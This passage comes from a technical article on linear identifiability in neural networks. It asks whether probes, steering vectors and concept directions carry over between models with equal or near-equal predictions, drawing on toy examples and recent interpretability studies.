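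Ablating the component along (1, 0) in model 1 leaves (0, 1), which gives logits of 0 and 1. Ablating the component along (0.5, −0.5) in model 2 leaves (0.5, 0.5), which gives logits of 1 and 1. Token b then has a probability of 58% in model 1 and 42% in model 2, although the models agreed on every prediction before the ablation.

The difference arises because ablation uses the direction twice. It takes a dot product with the direction, as a probe does, to measure how much to remove, and then subtracts that amount along the direction. Probes and directions convert differently between equivalent models, so a single vector can't serve as both in all of them.

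Ablation does carry over if it is modified to measure with a probe w and subtract along a direction v, where w·v = 1. In model 2 the converted probe is (2, 0), which gives context 1 a score of 2. Subtracting 2 times the converted direction (0.5, −0.5) from context 1's activation (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so the logits are 0 and 1, as in model 1.

Suppose a concept is present in context 1 and absent in context 3, and context 3 has the vector (0, 1) in both models. The difference of means, here context 1's vector minus context 3's, is a multiple of (1, 0) in model 1 and of (0.5, −0.5) in model 2. A probe with weights (1, 0) in model 1 gives contexts 1, 2 and 3 the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the converted probe (2, 0) gives the same scores in model 2. The probe and the difference of means point in the same direction in model 1 but are 45 degrees apart in model 2.

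A researcher could still use the difference of means as a probe, as Marks and Tegmark did when they scored statements by their dot product with the truth direction. This would give the three contexts different scores in model 1, but contexts 1 and 2 would both score 0.5 in model 2. Adding the probe's weights to context 1 as a steering vector gives logits of 3 and 1 in model 1, but 6 and 3 in model 2.

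| On the last layer | Same in every equivalent model? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and accuracy of a linear probe | Yes | 2, 1 and 0 in both models |
| Effect of adding a direction | Yes | Logits of 3 and 1 in both |
| Ablation with a separate probe and direction | Yes | Logits of 0 and 1 in both |
| Ordinary ablation | No | 0 and 1 in model 1, 1 and 1 in model 2 |
| A difference of means used as a probe | No | 2, 1 and 0 in model 1; 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in model 2 |
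| Probe weights used for steering | No | 3 and 1 in model 1, 6 and 3 in model 2 |
| Angles and lengths | No | Contexts 2 and 3 are 90 degrees apart in model 1 and 135 in model 2 |
| Principal components | No | On the first component, context 2 lies between the others in model 1 and at one end in model 2 |

The entries marked "yes" assume that the researcher converts each vector with A. Someone who copied (1, 0) into model 2 unchanged would get a different result. The entry on accuracy refers to the best possible probe. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe, and the size of the weights depends on the coordinates, so the same training recipe can find a better probe in one model than in its equivalent.

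### How far apart probes and directions are in practice

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the same distinction using terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging in 2014. A probe is a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to recover. A difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A filter may give weight to a dimension unrelated to the concept to cancel noise that the dimension shares with an informative one.

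In trained models, a probe's weights and the matching pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes in the hidden layers of two models and found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 for Llama 3.1 and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, at 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the pattern. The researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions. The median similarity between the two least similar versions was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights in the two models, and 0.99 for the pattern.

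The paper computes the pattern by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which measures how the activations' entries vary together. On the last layer, equivalent models have corresponding patterns, because converting the probe and the covariance matrix to another model's coordinates and then multiplying them gives the converted direction. In the example, multiplying model 2's probe (2, 0) by the covariance matrix of its three context vectors gives a multiple of (0.5, −0.5), the difference of means.

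Some methods produce a direction between a filter and a pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means as a setting λ increases, and evaluates each one as both a probe and a steering vector. The probe converts between equivalent models by the rule for filters, and the difference of means by the rule for patterns. An intermediate direction generally follows neither rule, so the same value of λ can pick out unrelated directions in two models that make the same predictions.

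Adding a direction has the same effect in equivalent models, but the effect may not show which direction was added. On the last layer, under the diversity condition, two different vectors always change some logit differently. But researchers usually judge steering by a broad change in behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically different vectors in the middle layers of two models changed behaviour in the same way. It concludes that successful steering alone doesn't justify claiming that a vector represents a particular concept.

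### Choosing coordinates

Angles would be comparable if there were a standard way to choose the coordinates. Cain recommends either whitening the vectors or using comparisons that don't change under any invertible linear map. Whitening rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If we whiten two equivalent last layers over the same contexts, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves angles unchanged.

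The result of whitening depends on which contexts the researcher chose. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal, so a right angle between two whitened directions isn't good evidence that a model treats the concepts as independent.

Many common similarity measures stay the same under some linear maps but not all. Centred kernel alignment, for example, compares two networks by how similarly they relate pairs of inputs, and is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) checks measures much as Cain did, by changing the hidden coordinates while keeping the inputs and outputs fixed.

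Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the geometry of a model's representations should come from its behaviour. They measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the resulting probability distributions differ, so the distance is the same in every model that makes the same predictions. They use this geometry to design dual steering, which steers with a linear probe, and prove that it changes the target concept while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. Using a probe to steer is therefore not always a mistake, but it requires a geometry that ordinary vector addition doesn't supply.

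### Why are the plots so tidy?

Researchers may keep finding the same linear patterns in different models because they find only the patterns that all equivalent models must share. The all-or-none theorem suggests this, and Marconato and colleagues compare the idea to the principle in physics that laws should not depend on the choice of coordinates. The tidy principal-component plots are evidence against this explanation, because an equivalent model with large distortions in its idle components would not produce them.

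The diversity condition would be enough to resolve the puzzle for parallel lines, and most of the open models that Carlini and colleagues checked come close to meeting it. Without idle components, equivalent models of the same width differ by an invertible linear map. Such a map keeps parallel lines parallel, and so does projecting them onto a plot.

The diversity condition doesn't explain why a concept shows up in these plots, because an invertible map can change which directions are the principal components. If true and false statements separate along one model's first component, an equivalent model could stretch an unrelated direction, such as one that varies with sentence length, by a factor of 1,000. A linear probe would separate the statements equally well in both models, but the second model's plot would show mostly sentence length.

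When plots from separately trained models show the same concepts, something beyond their predictions must be limiting the map between the models, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm. Developers start training from random weights of similar size in every direction, which might discourage extreme stretching. The theorem can't be used to test this explanation, because it doesn't depend on how a network came to compute f and g.

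## What if two models make only nearly the same predictions?

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions, so linear identifiability matters in practice only if models with nearly the same predictions have last layers that are nearly linear transforms of each other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* defines a property of this kind, ε-near-identifiability, which allows an error of size ε. Whether a similar property holds for language models depends on how "nearly" is defined.

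The usual measure is the KL divergence. For one context x, the divergence between a model p and a model p′ is

KL = Σ p(y|x) · log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Researchers then average it over contexts. It is 0 only if the two models agree. Training a language model to predict text amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the text and the model, so it is also the kind of closeness that training aims for.

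KL divergence weights each token by its probability p(y|x), so unlikely tokens get almost no weight. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" one model gives "banana" a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a trillion, and both give all the rest to "Paris". The KL divergence between them is about 0.00001, but the log ratio of "banana" to "Paris" is −13.8 in the first model and −27.6 in the second. The proof of linear identifiability recovers context vectors from these log ratios.

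### Close predictions from unrelated vectors

Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness to build pairs of models that are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but whose context vectors are far from linear transforms of each other. A small version needs only four tokens, a to d, and a last layer with two entries.

| Context | Likeliest token in both models | Context vector in model 1 | Context vector in model 2 |
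|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Context 2 | b | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Context 3 | c | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Context 4 | d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each model, a token's vector points the same way as the context vector in its row but is ρ times as long. Model 2 is model 1 with the vectors for b and c swapped, along with the vectors for the contexts that predict them. No linear map converts one set of context vectors into the other, because the vectors for contexts 1 and 3 sum to (0, 0) in model 1 and to (1, 1) in model 2.

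In every context, both models give the highest probability to the same token, and they differ only in how they rank the others. After context 1, model 1 gives b, c and d the logits 0, −ρ and 0, while model 2 gives them −ρ, 0 and 0. If ρ = 3, the likeliest token gets 91% in both models and the KL divergence is 0.13. If ρ = 10, the likeliest token gets 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005. Lengthening the token vectors lowers the probability of the tokens on which the models disagree, without changing the context vectors.

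A linear probe can give different results on the two models. Suppose contexts 1 and 2 contain true statements and contexts 3 and 4 false ones. In model 1, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the true statements a score of 1 and the false ones a score of −1. In model 2, the two true statements lie on opposite sides of the origin along one axis and the two false statements on opposite sides along the other, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four wrong. Only model 1 has a truth direction on these contexts, although the models would be hard to tell apart from their outputs alone.

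Nielsen and colleagues proved that such pairs exist whenever the vocabulary has more tokens than the last layer has entries, as it does in language models. They also simulated one pair while increasing the length of the token vectors:

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
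| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold while the correlation stayed near zero.

It follows that if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar context vectors. In ordinary text, most contexts can continue in several ways, but Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible. The other tens of thousands then have probabilities near zero, which leaves the same room for context vectors to differ.

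### Does training produce such pairs?

A proof that these models exist doesn't show that training ever produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last layer had only two entries, so they could plot it. In every run the images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and cars, were always neighbours, but other clusters changed places between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. These two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their context vectors (here, the image vectors) was only 0.55.

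This is limited evidence because the two classifiers were not close in KL divergence, which was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, more than in the first row of the simulation. A classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would have a loss of 2.30, so neither network was very good, and they made different mistakes. The experiment shows that two models with the same score can have different last layers, but not that trained models with nearly the same predictions can.

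Another experiment suggests that the problem shrinks as networks get wider. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and twenty random starts for each width. Among the networks that were more than 90% accurate, wider ones had more similar predictions and more similar last layers, and the results varied less from run to run. Roeder and colleagues saw the same trend in their photograph experiment. Language models are far wider than any of these networks, so they may avoid the worst cases, but a trend in toy problems is weak evidence for that.

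Nielsen and colleagues measured how close two models' predictions are with a distance they defined, which compares rescaled log probabilities. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the models' last layers, on a scale where 1 means unrelated, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of entries in the last layer. The guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when 2dε is below 1. For the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, that requires ε below 0.0007. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative.

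### Logit distance

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure and gets stronger results. First shift the token vectors so that they average to zero, which doesn't change any prediction. The squared logit distance is then

D² = the average over contexts of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²,

where u(y) and u′(y) are the two models' logits for token y. Each shifted logit equals the token's log probability minus the average log probability of all tokens, so D depends only on what the models predict. Unlike the KL divergence, it counts every token equally, however unlikely the token is.

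In the example with four tokens, two logits differ by ρ in every context, so D is ρ√2. When ρ grows from 3 to 10, the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.13 to 0.0005, but D rises from 4.2 to 14.1.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar context vectors. If the last layer has d entries, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(d·μ),

where μ measures how much the logits vary from context to context. More exactly, the logits of a model with d entries can vary in only d independent directions, and μ is the variance along the direction in which they vary least. If D² is 1% of d·μ, the correlation is at least 0.99. In the four-token example D² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ and promises nothing, as it should. The actual correlation is 0.5.

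μ measures how well a model meets the diversity condition. If a model violates the condition, μ = 0 and the theorem doesn't apply. The smallest GPT-2 violates it if it uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. A model that barely uses one dimension has a tiny μ, so D must be tiny as well. A more detailed version of the bound helps here because it weights each canonical correlation by the variance of the logits along one of the d directions, so the correlations with large weights must be high even if the others are not. This version also allows the two models to have different widths.

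### How well a concept survives

The step from vectors to concepts is short. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* calls a concept linearly encoded if some linear probe on the context vectors, followed by a softmax, gives exactly the concept's probabilities. Suppose model 1 encodes a concept in this way. If its token vectors span the last layer, we can write the probe's weights as a combination of token vectors, which makes each of the probe's scores a weighted sum of model 1's logits. We can then apply the same weights to the logits of model 2, which gives a linear probe on model 2's context vectors. The scores of the two probes differ only as far as the logits do, and the theorem says that

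KL divergence between the concept and the best probe on model 2 ≤ ½ · a² · D².

Here a is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a list of logits. If the concept's two scores are the logits of two tokens, a is 1, and a logit distance of 0.2 guarantees that some probe on model 2 comes within 0.02 of the concept. If the concept depends on small differences between many logits, a is large and the guarantee is weak.

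When D = 0, the theorem reduces to the earlier result that equivalent models share their linear probes, and when D is small, the models share them approximately. The theorem covers probes but not steering. According to the paper, relational linearity and parallel token differences should also survive a small logit distance, but it leaves the analysis to later work.

### What the KL divergence can guarantee

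It remains to ask when a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance. One direction is easy, since the KL divergence is never more than D²/2. For the other direction, let τ be the smallest probability that either model ever gives to any token. If τ is below one third, then

D² ≤ (4 · log(τ)²/τ) · KL.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, because the probabilities add up to 1. At that value log(τ) is −10.8, its square is 117, and the factor is 4 × 117 × 50,000, or about 23 million. The factor is this small only if the model gives all tokens the same probability in every context. If the smallest probability is one in ten billion, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³.

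Suppose we want to guarantee that a typical logit differs by no more than 1 between the two models, so that D² is at most 50,000. The KL divergence would have to be below 0.002 in the best case, and below 0.000000003 if the smallest probability is one in ten billion.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives an example in which one model assigns an outcome the probability 2τ and the other assigns it τ. The log probabilities differ by log 2 however small τ is, while the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to τ. The factor 1/τ in the bound is therefore unavoidable, and a better proof could improve only the logarithms.

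These are worst cases. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have found linearly similar last layers in models trained with the standard loss, and suggests that something other than the loss, such as what happens early in training, may cause the similarity. The theorems show only that closeness in KL divergence isn't enough to explain it.

### Distillation experiments

Distillation is a convenient way to test this because it trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* compares students trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, the standard method, with students trained to minimise the squared or absolute difference between their logits and the teacher's. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained five teachers and then five students of each kind per teacher.

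The first dataset has synthetic points in seven spiral-shaped classes. The second, CIFAR-100, has photographs in 100 classes, and the third, SUB, has generated pictures of birds from 33 species. The last layers had 2, 50 and 10 entries, respectively. The table gives test results for the students that minimised the KL divergence and those that minimised squared logit differences.

| Dataset | Student minimised | Label accuracy | KL divergence from teacher | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
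|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 92.9% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 91.9% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

The researchers also used the bird pictures to test concepts. Each generated picture showed a bird with one of 33 attributes altered, such as the colour of its crest. The researchers trained the teachers on both species and attributes, so that a linear probe on a teacher's last layer could identify the attribute 92% of the time. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the species. When students were trained to minimise the KL divergence, probes on them identified the attribute 5.5% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. When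 students were trained to match logits, probes reached 75% with absolute differences and 72% with squared ones. All the students were about as good as the teacher at naming the species.

So a student can match its teacher's answers and lose nearly all of the concepts that a probe finds in the teacher. Every student had access to the information, since students and teachers received the same features of each picture from the image model DINOv2. But naming the species doesn't require the colour of the crest. The teacher's output carries traces of the attribute in the relative probabilities of very unlikely species, but these have little effect on the KL divergence.

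An experiment with narrower students fits this account. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence needed only three entries in their last layer to match the teacher's accuracy on species. Adding entries, up to the teacher's ten, hardly improved their accuracy on attributes. Students trained to match logits needed six entries to match the teacher on species, and their accuracy on attributes kept improving as their last layers grew.

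However, the experiments don't isolate the effect in the theorem. On the synthetic data and the birds, the students trained to minimise KL divergence ended up with a higher KL divergence from the teacher than the others, so these aren't cases where predictions nearly match but vectors differ. Part of the gap may come from how easily each objective can be optimised. CIFAR-100 is a better comparison because the two kinds of student had about the same KL divergence from the teacher, and matching logits still raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.76. But both were far from the teacher, so this isn't a test of models that nearly agree either.

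Matching every logit also has a drawback. The paper notes that a teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels may be noise, which a student would then copy. Similarly, a finding about a concept that appears only in the ratios between the probabilities of very unlikely tokens still describes the model's predictive distribution, but it is a poor guide to the training text, because the training loss hardly constrains those ratios.

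### Evidence from language models

All of these experiments used small classifiers, and the paper leaves language models to future work. Two other studies come near the question.

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model of width 1,024, into five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. They trained the students to minimise the KL divergence, but none came very close to matching the teacher's predictions. The narrowest finished with a divergence of 1.32 per token, and even the student as wide as the teacher finished with 0.59, hundreds of times the best-case threshold of 0.002. Sarkar and Deka then trained probes on layer 12 of the teacher and of three students to recognise six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French, contained code or was about sports. Accuracy changed by only 1.27 percentage points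 on average. Probes recognised French with 99.4% accuracy in the teacher and 98.9% in the narrowest student.

This result may seem opposite to the one with birds because the concepts are of a different kind. A model has to detect that a text is in French to predict the next word well, so a student that learns only from the likely tokens still has to learn to do this. A student that only had to name a bird's species didn't need to learn its crest colour. If this explanation is right, KL divergence preserves concepts that change which tokens are likely, while other concepts may or may not be preserved.

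The study can't confirm the explanation, since it included no students that matched logits. It also examined a middle layer, which the theorems don't cover, and it had no untrained network as a baseline for how much a probe could read from the text without any learning. Finally, the training used a temperature of 2, dividing the logits by 2 before the softmax, which raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens and so gives them more weight than the ordinary KL divergence does.

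Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured the logit difference between language models in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, a study of 67 open models with up to 117 billion weights. They compared pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The closer two models' logits were, the more the models agreed on which input words most affected their predictions, and on which words received the most attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text. They also proved that two models with nearly the same next-token distributions must respond similarly to small changes in the input if both respond smoothly.

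This is the best sign so far that real language models with similar logits also tend to be similar internally. Part of the pattern may come from shared ancestry, however, since models with the same tokenizer often come from the same developer, and some are further-trained versions of others. Maiorca and colleagues also measured attention and influence, not context vectors or probes, so the bound on linearly encoded concepts has not yet been tested directly in a language model. A direct test would compute D and μ for pairs of models with a shared vocabulary, and check whether a concept that a probe can read from one model's last layer becomes harder to read from the other's as D grows.

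## Does the result cover the hidden layers, where most directions are found?

Linear identifiability covers only the last layer, but researchers usually find truth directions in middle layers. No proof based on predictions alone could extend the result to hidden layers, because two networks with very different hidden layers can make identical predictions.

### Undoing a distortion

Cain changed a layer's coordinates and undid the change in the next weights. A similar method works for nonlinear changes. A second network can apply any invertible function to a hidden layer's activations, then apply the inverse just after that layer. Everything from then on is the same as in the original network, so the predictions are too.

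Suppose a hidden layer has two entries. In network 1, the first entry is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one that contains "not". Network 2 has the same second entry, but its first entry is the product of network 1's two entries, so it shows whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed.

| Statement | Activations in network 1 | Activations in network 2 |
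|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Poland (false) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Paris is not in Poland (true) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The next layer of network 2 multiplies the two entries, which gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. From there the two networks are identical. Network 1 has a truth direction, (2, 0), which is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. In network 2 both averages are (0, 0), so their difference is also (0, 0), and no linear probe classifies more than three of the four statements correctly.

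Both networks still contain the information about truth. A network computes its last layer from its hidden layers, so if a probe can read a concept from the last layer, each earlier layer must contain it in some form, perhaps spread over several token positions. The predictions don't determine whether that form is linear. Every distribution-equivalent network can therefore carry information about truth in its hidden layers, though some may lack a truth direction in a given hidden layer.

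A particular architecture may not permit every distortion. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads a running vector and adds its own output to it. *ARO* (2026) describes a change that a common version of this design permits. If we rotate the running vector in the same way at every layer, and adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it, the network computes the same function. The rotation preserves angles and lengths, so it is harmless for most findings. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) instead rescales the running vector by a different amount at each layer. This also preserves the function, but the new network needs an extra multiplier on the path that carries the vector forward, and the standard design has none.

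Networks with the same architecture and the same predictions may thus differ less internally than the general argument suggests, as is the case for the angles between token vectors that Carlini and colleagues studied. But neither result rules out a second set of weights in the same architecture that computes the same predictions in a different way.

### When hidden layers must nearly agree

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* extends the theory to hidden layers by adding an assumption about the layers after them. The paper distinguishes two properties that researchers often confuse. A model's representations are statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy learns the same ones, up to a simple transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the factors that generated the data.

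The paper illustrates the difference with linear regression. If we fit a straight line to data from a curve, everyone with enough data will get the same line, even though the real relationship is curved. Similarly, a direction might turn up in every copy of a language model and still track what people commonly believe instead of what is true. Structural claims are hard to check because checking them requires knowing the real factors. Even in synthetic tests where the factors are known, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) found that the standard scores can wrongly indicate success or failure when their assumptions don't hold.

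The theorem for hidden layers is about statistical identifiability. Write h(x) for a hidden layer's activations and K for the function that the later layers compute from them. If a second network has the same outputs, then

K(h(x)) = K′(h′(x)), so h′(x) = K′⁻¹(K(h(x))),

provided that K′ has an inverse. So far this allows any distortion, including the one in the Paris example. Now assume that K and K′ never stretch or shrink the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L. The combined map from h to h′ then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid motion, which is a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The theorem concludes that there is a rigid motion R with

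‖h′(x) − R(h(x))‖ ≤ c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

for essentially every input x. Here Δ is the largest distance between any two activations, and c depends only on the number of dimensions. If L = 0, the hidden layers match exactly up to a rigid motion, so angles between directions are the same in both networks.

This assumption excludes the Paris example if L is below 0.19. The distance between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Poland" is 2 in network 1 and 2.83 in network 2. To produce the same outputs, the later layers of at least one network must therefore stretch or shrink some distances by a factor of 1.19 or more.

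The bound is a very loose guarantee, though. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8. If the later layers change distances by up to 1%, the bound allows an error of 2.7 times Δ, which any two sets of activations of that size would satisfy. The bound guarantees an error of at most a tenth of Δ only if the later layers change no distance by more than about 0.0014%. The constant c never decreases as dimensions are added, and language models have thousands of dimensions.

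Language models raise a further difficulty. The theorem assumes that the two networks' outputs match exactly, and the paper treats the last layer as the output. But equal predictions determine the last layer only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch distances by any factor. One could use the logits as the output instead, since they match once we subtract their average, but the assumption about distances would then have to hold all the way from the hidden layer to the logits.

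The paper's main stated limitation is that this assumption is hard to test. As indirect support, it cites several common training practices, such as penalising large weights, that push networks towards preserving distances.

### Tests of the theorem

The researchers first tested the theorem where they could control L. They trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. A setting α between 0 and 1 controlled how far the activation function departed from a straight line. Distances in the three-layer decoder could change by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 at α = 0.5 and 1.4 at α = 0.9. As α approached 1, the compressed representations of the two autoencoders in a pair came closer to differing only by a rigid motion, as the theorem predicts. But the network is linear at α = 1, so the theorem works best on nearly linear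 networks, which are the least like those people use.

They then compared pairs of existing models trained with the same method on the same dataset. For each pair, they found the best rigid motion (with one overall scale factor) and the best linear map for converting one model's representations into the other's. The table shows the average remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

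| Pair | Layer compared | Error after rigid motion | Error after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model, trained twice | Last layer | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | Output of the encoder | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | Output of the encoder | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained twice | Last layer | 0.206 | 0.175 |

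Only the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image, test the new theorem, because the encoder's output passes through a nonlinear decoder before it reaches the loss. The language model was compared at its last layer, where Roeder and colleagues' theorem already applies. The errors are larger than they look because they are measured relative to the largest distance between representations, which can be much greater than a typical one. There is no figure for unrelated models to compare them with. In the autoencoders, a linear map left less than half the error of a rigid motion. A linear map has more freedom to fit, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these hidden layers differ by more than a rotation.

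### Networks that compute the same thing differently

Other researchers have looked for networks whose hidden layers differ but whose outputs are the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a very simple network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, and describes every pair of matrices that solves a given task perfectly. In one task, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that made the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly.

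The hidden layer becomes much less arbitrary if we also require the weights to be as small as possible. All the smallest-weight solutions have the same hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection, and items close together in the hierarchy have similar activations. These solutions also discard input features that don't matter for the task, whereas other solutions may keep them. A probe for such a feature could therefore succeed on one network and fail on another that does the task equally well.

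Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network towards the orderly solutions. Resistance to noise in the weights was enough, because it favours small weights and small activations. Good performance on new data was not enough, and neither was resistance to noise in the inputs. So if trained networks have similar hidden layers, this may be because training favours solutions with small weights and activations, not because the task requires those layers.

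They also changed the weights of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, until its hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Every predicted label on the training set stayed the same, but the probabilities did not, so this is a weaker condition than distribution equivalence. However, changes that preserved the output exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons whose output is unused, were enough to scramble the similarities between images in the hidden layer.

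*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so one can plot every hidden neuron's response as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to mutate further. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, by ordinary gradient descent to copy the finished skull.

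In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing single weights in the bred network produced sensible variations, such as a narrower mouth or a wink. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's pattern a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and those pieces interfere with unrelated ones.

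Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network is just using rotated coordinates, because many of its neurons respond to fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also changed coordinates using principal components and varied the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. The networks are tiny, and because ordinary training produced only one of them, the comparison doesn't show how much two ordinary training runs differ.

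Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each. This is weak evidence about current models, and a counting error doesn't show what the hidden layers are doing. Correct answers wouldn't settle the matter either, since the copied skull is correct everywhere.

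In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, they replaced units' activations with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

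They repeated this with GPT-2 and five other models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. GPT-2 needed three attention heads, the components that move information between positions, while the other five needed two each. Under a stricter standard, the number of heads needed also varied among those five.

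These models have the same accuracy on one task but not the same predictive distribution, so some of their internal differences may come with differences in their predictions. He and colleagues also built two networks that an experimenter cannot tell apart by setting the input and reading the output at a fixed delay, however many trials they run. One network has four units that feed back into each other, and the other passes its signal along a chain. But recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

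Hidden layers can be ambiguous even when we study only one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subsets of the network performed the task perfectly on their own, and each had several valid interpretations.

### Many steering vectors with one effect

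Steering vectors raise the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses the fact that adding a small vector v to a hidden layer changes the logits by roughly Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activations. If adding some nonzero vector v₀ doesn't affect the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + cv₀ has the same effect as v for any number c, and infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions steer the model the same way. The diversity condition rules out such a v₀ at the last layer, but it doesn't apply to hidden layers.

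The matrix J changes with context, so the proof has to assume that v₀ has no effect on the later layers' output in any context. If some directions do have no effect, the later layers reduce distances along them to zero, which violates the assumption behind the theorem on rigid motions. The more freedom there is in choosing a steering vector, the less reason there is to expect two models' hidden layers to match.

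The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), the researchers wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the difference in average activations at the middle layer as the steering vector. They added random vectors at right angles to it, steered the models on 100 new prompts, and had separate classifiers score the replies for the trait.

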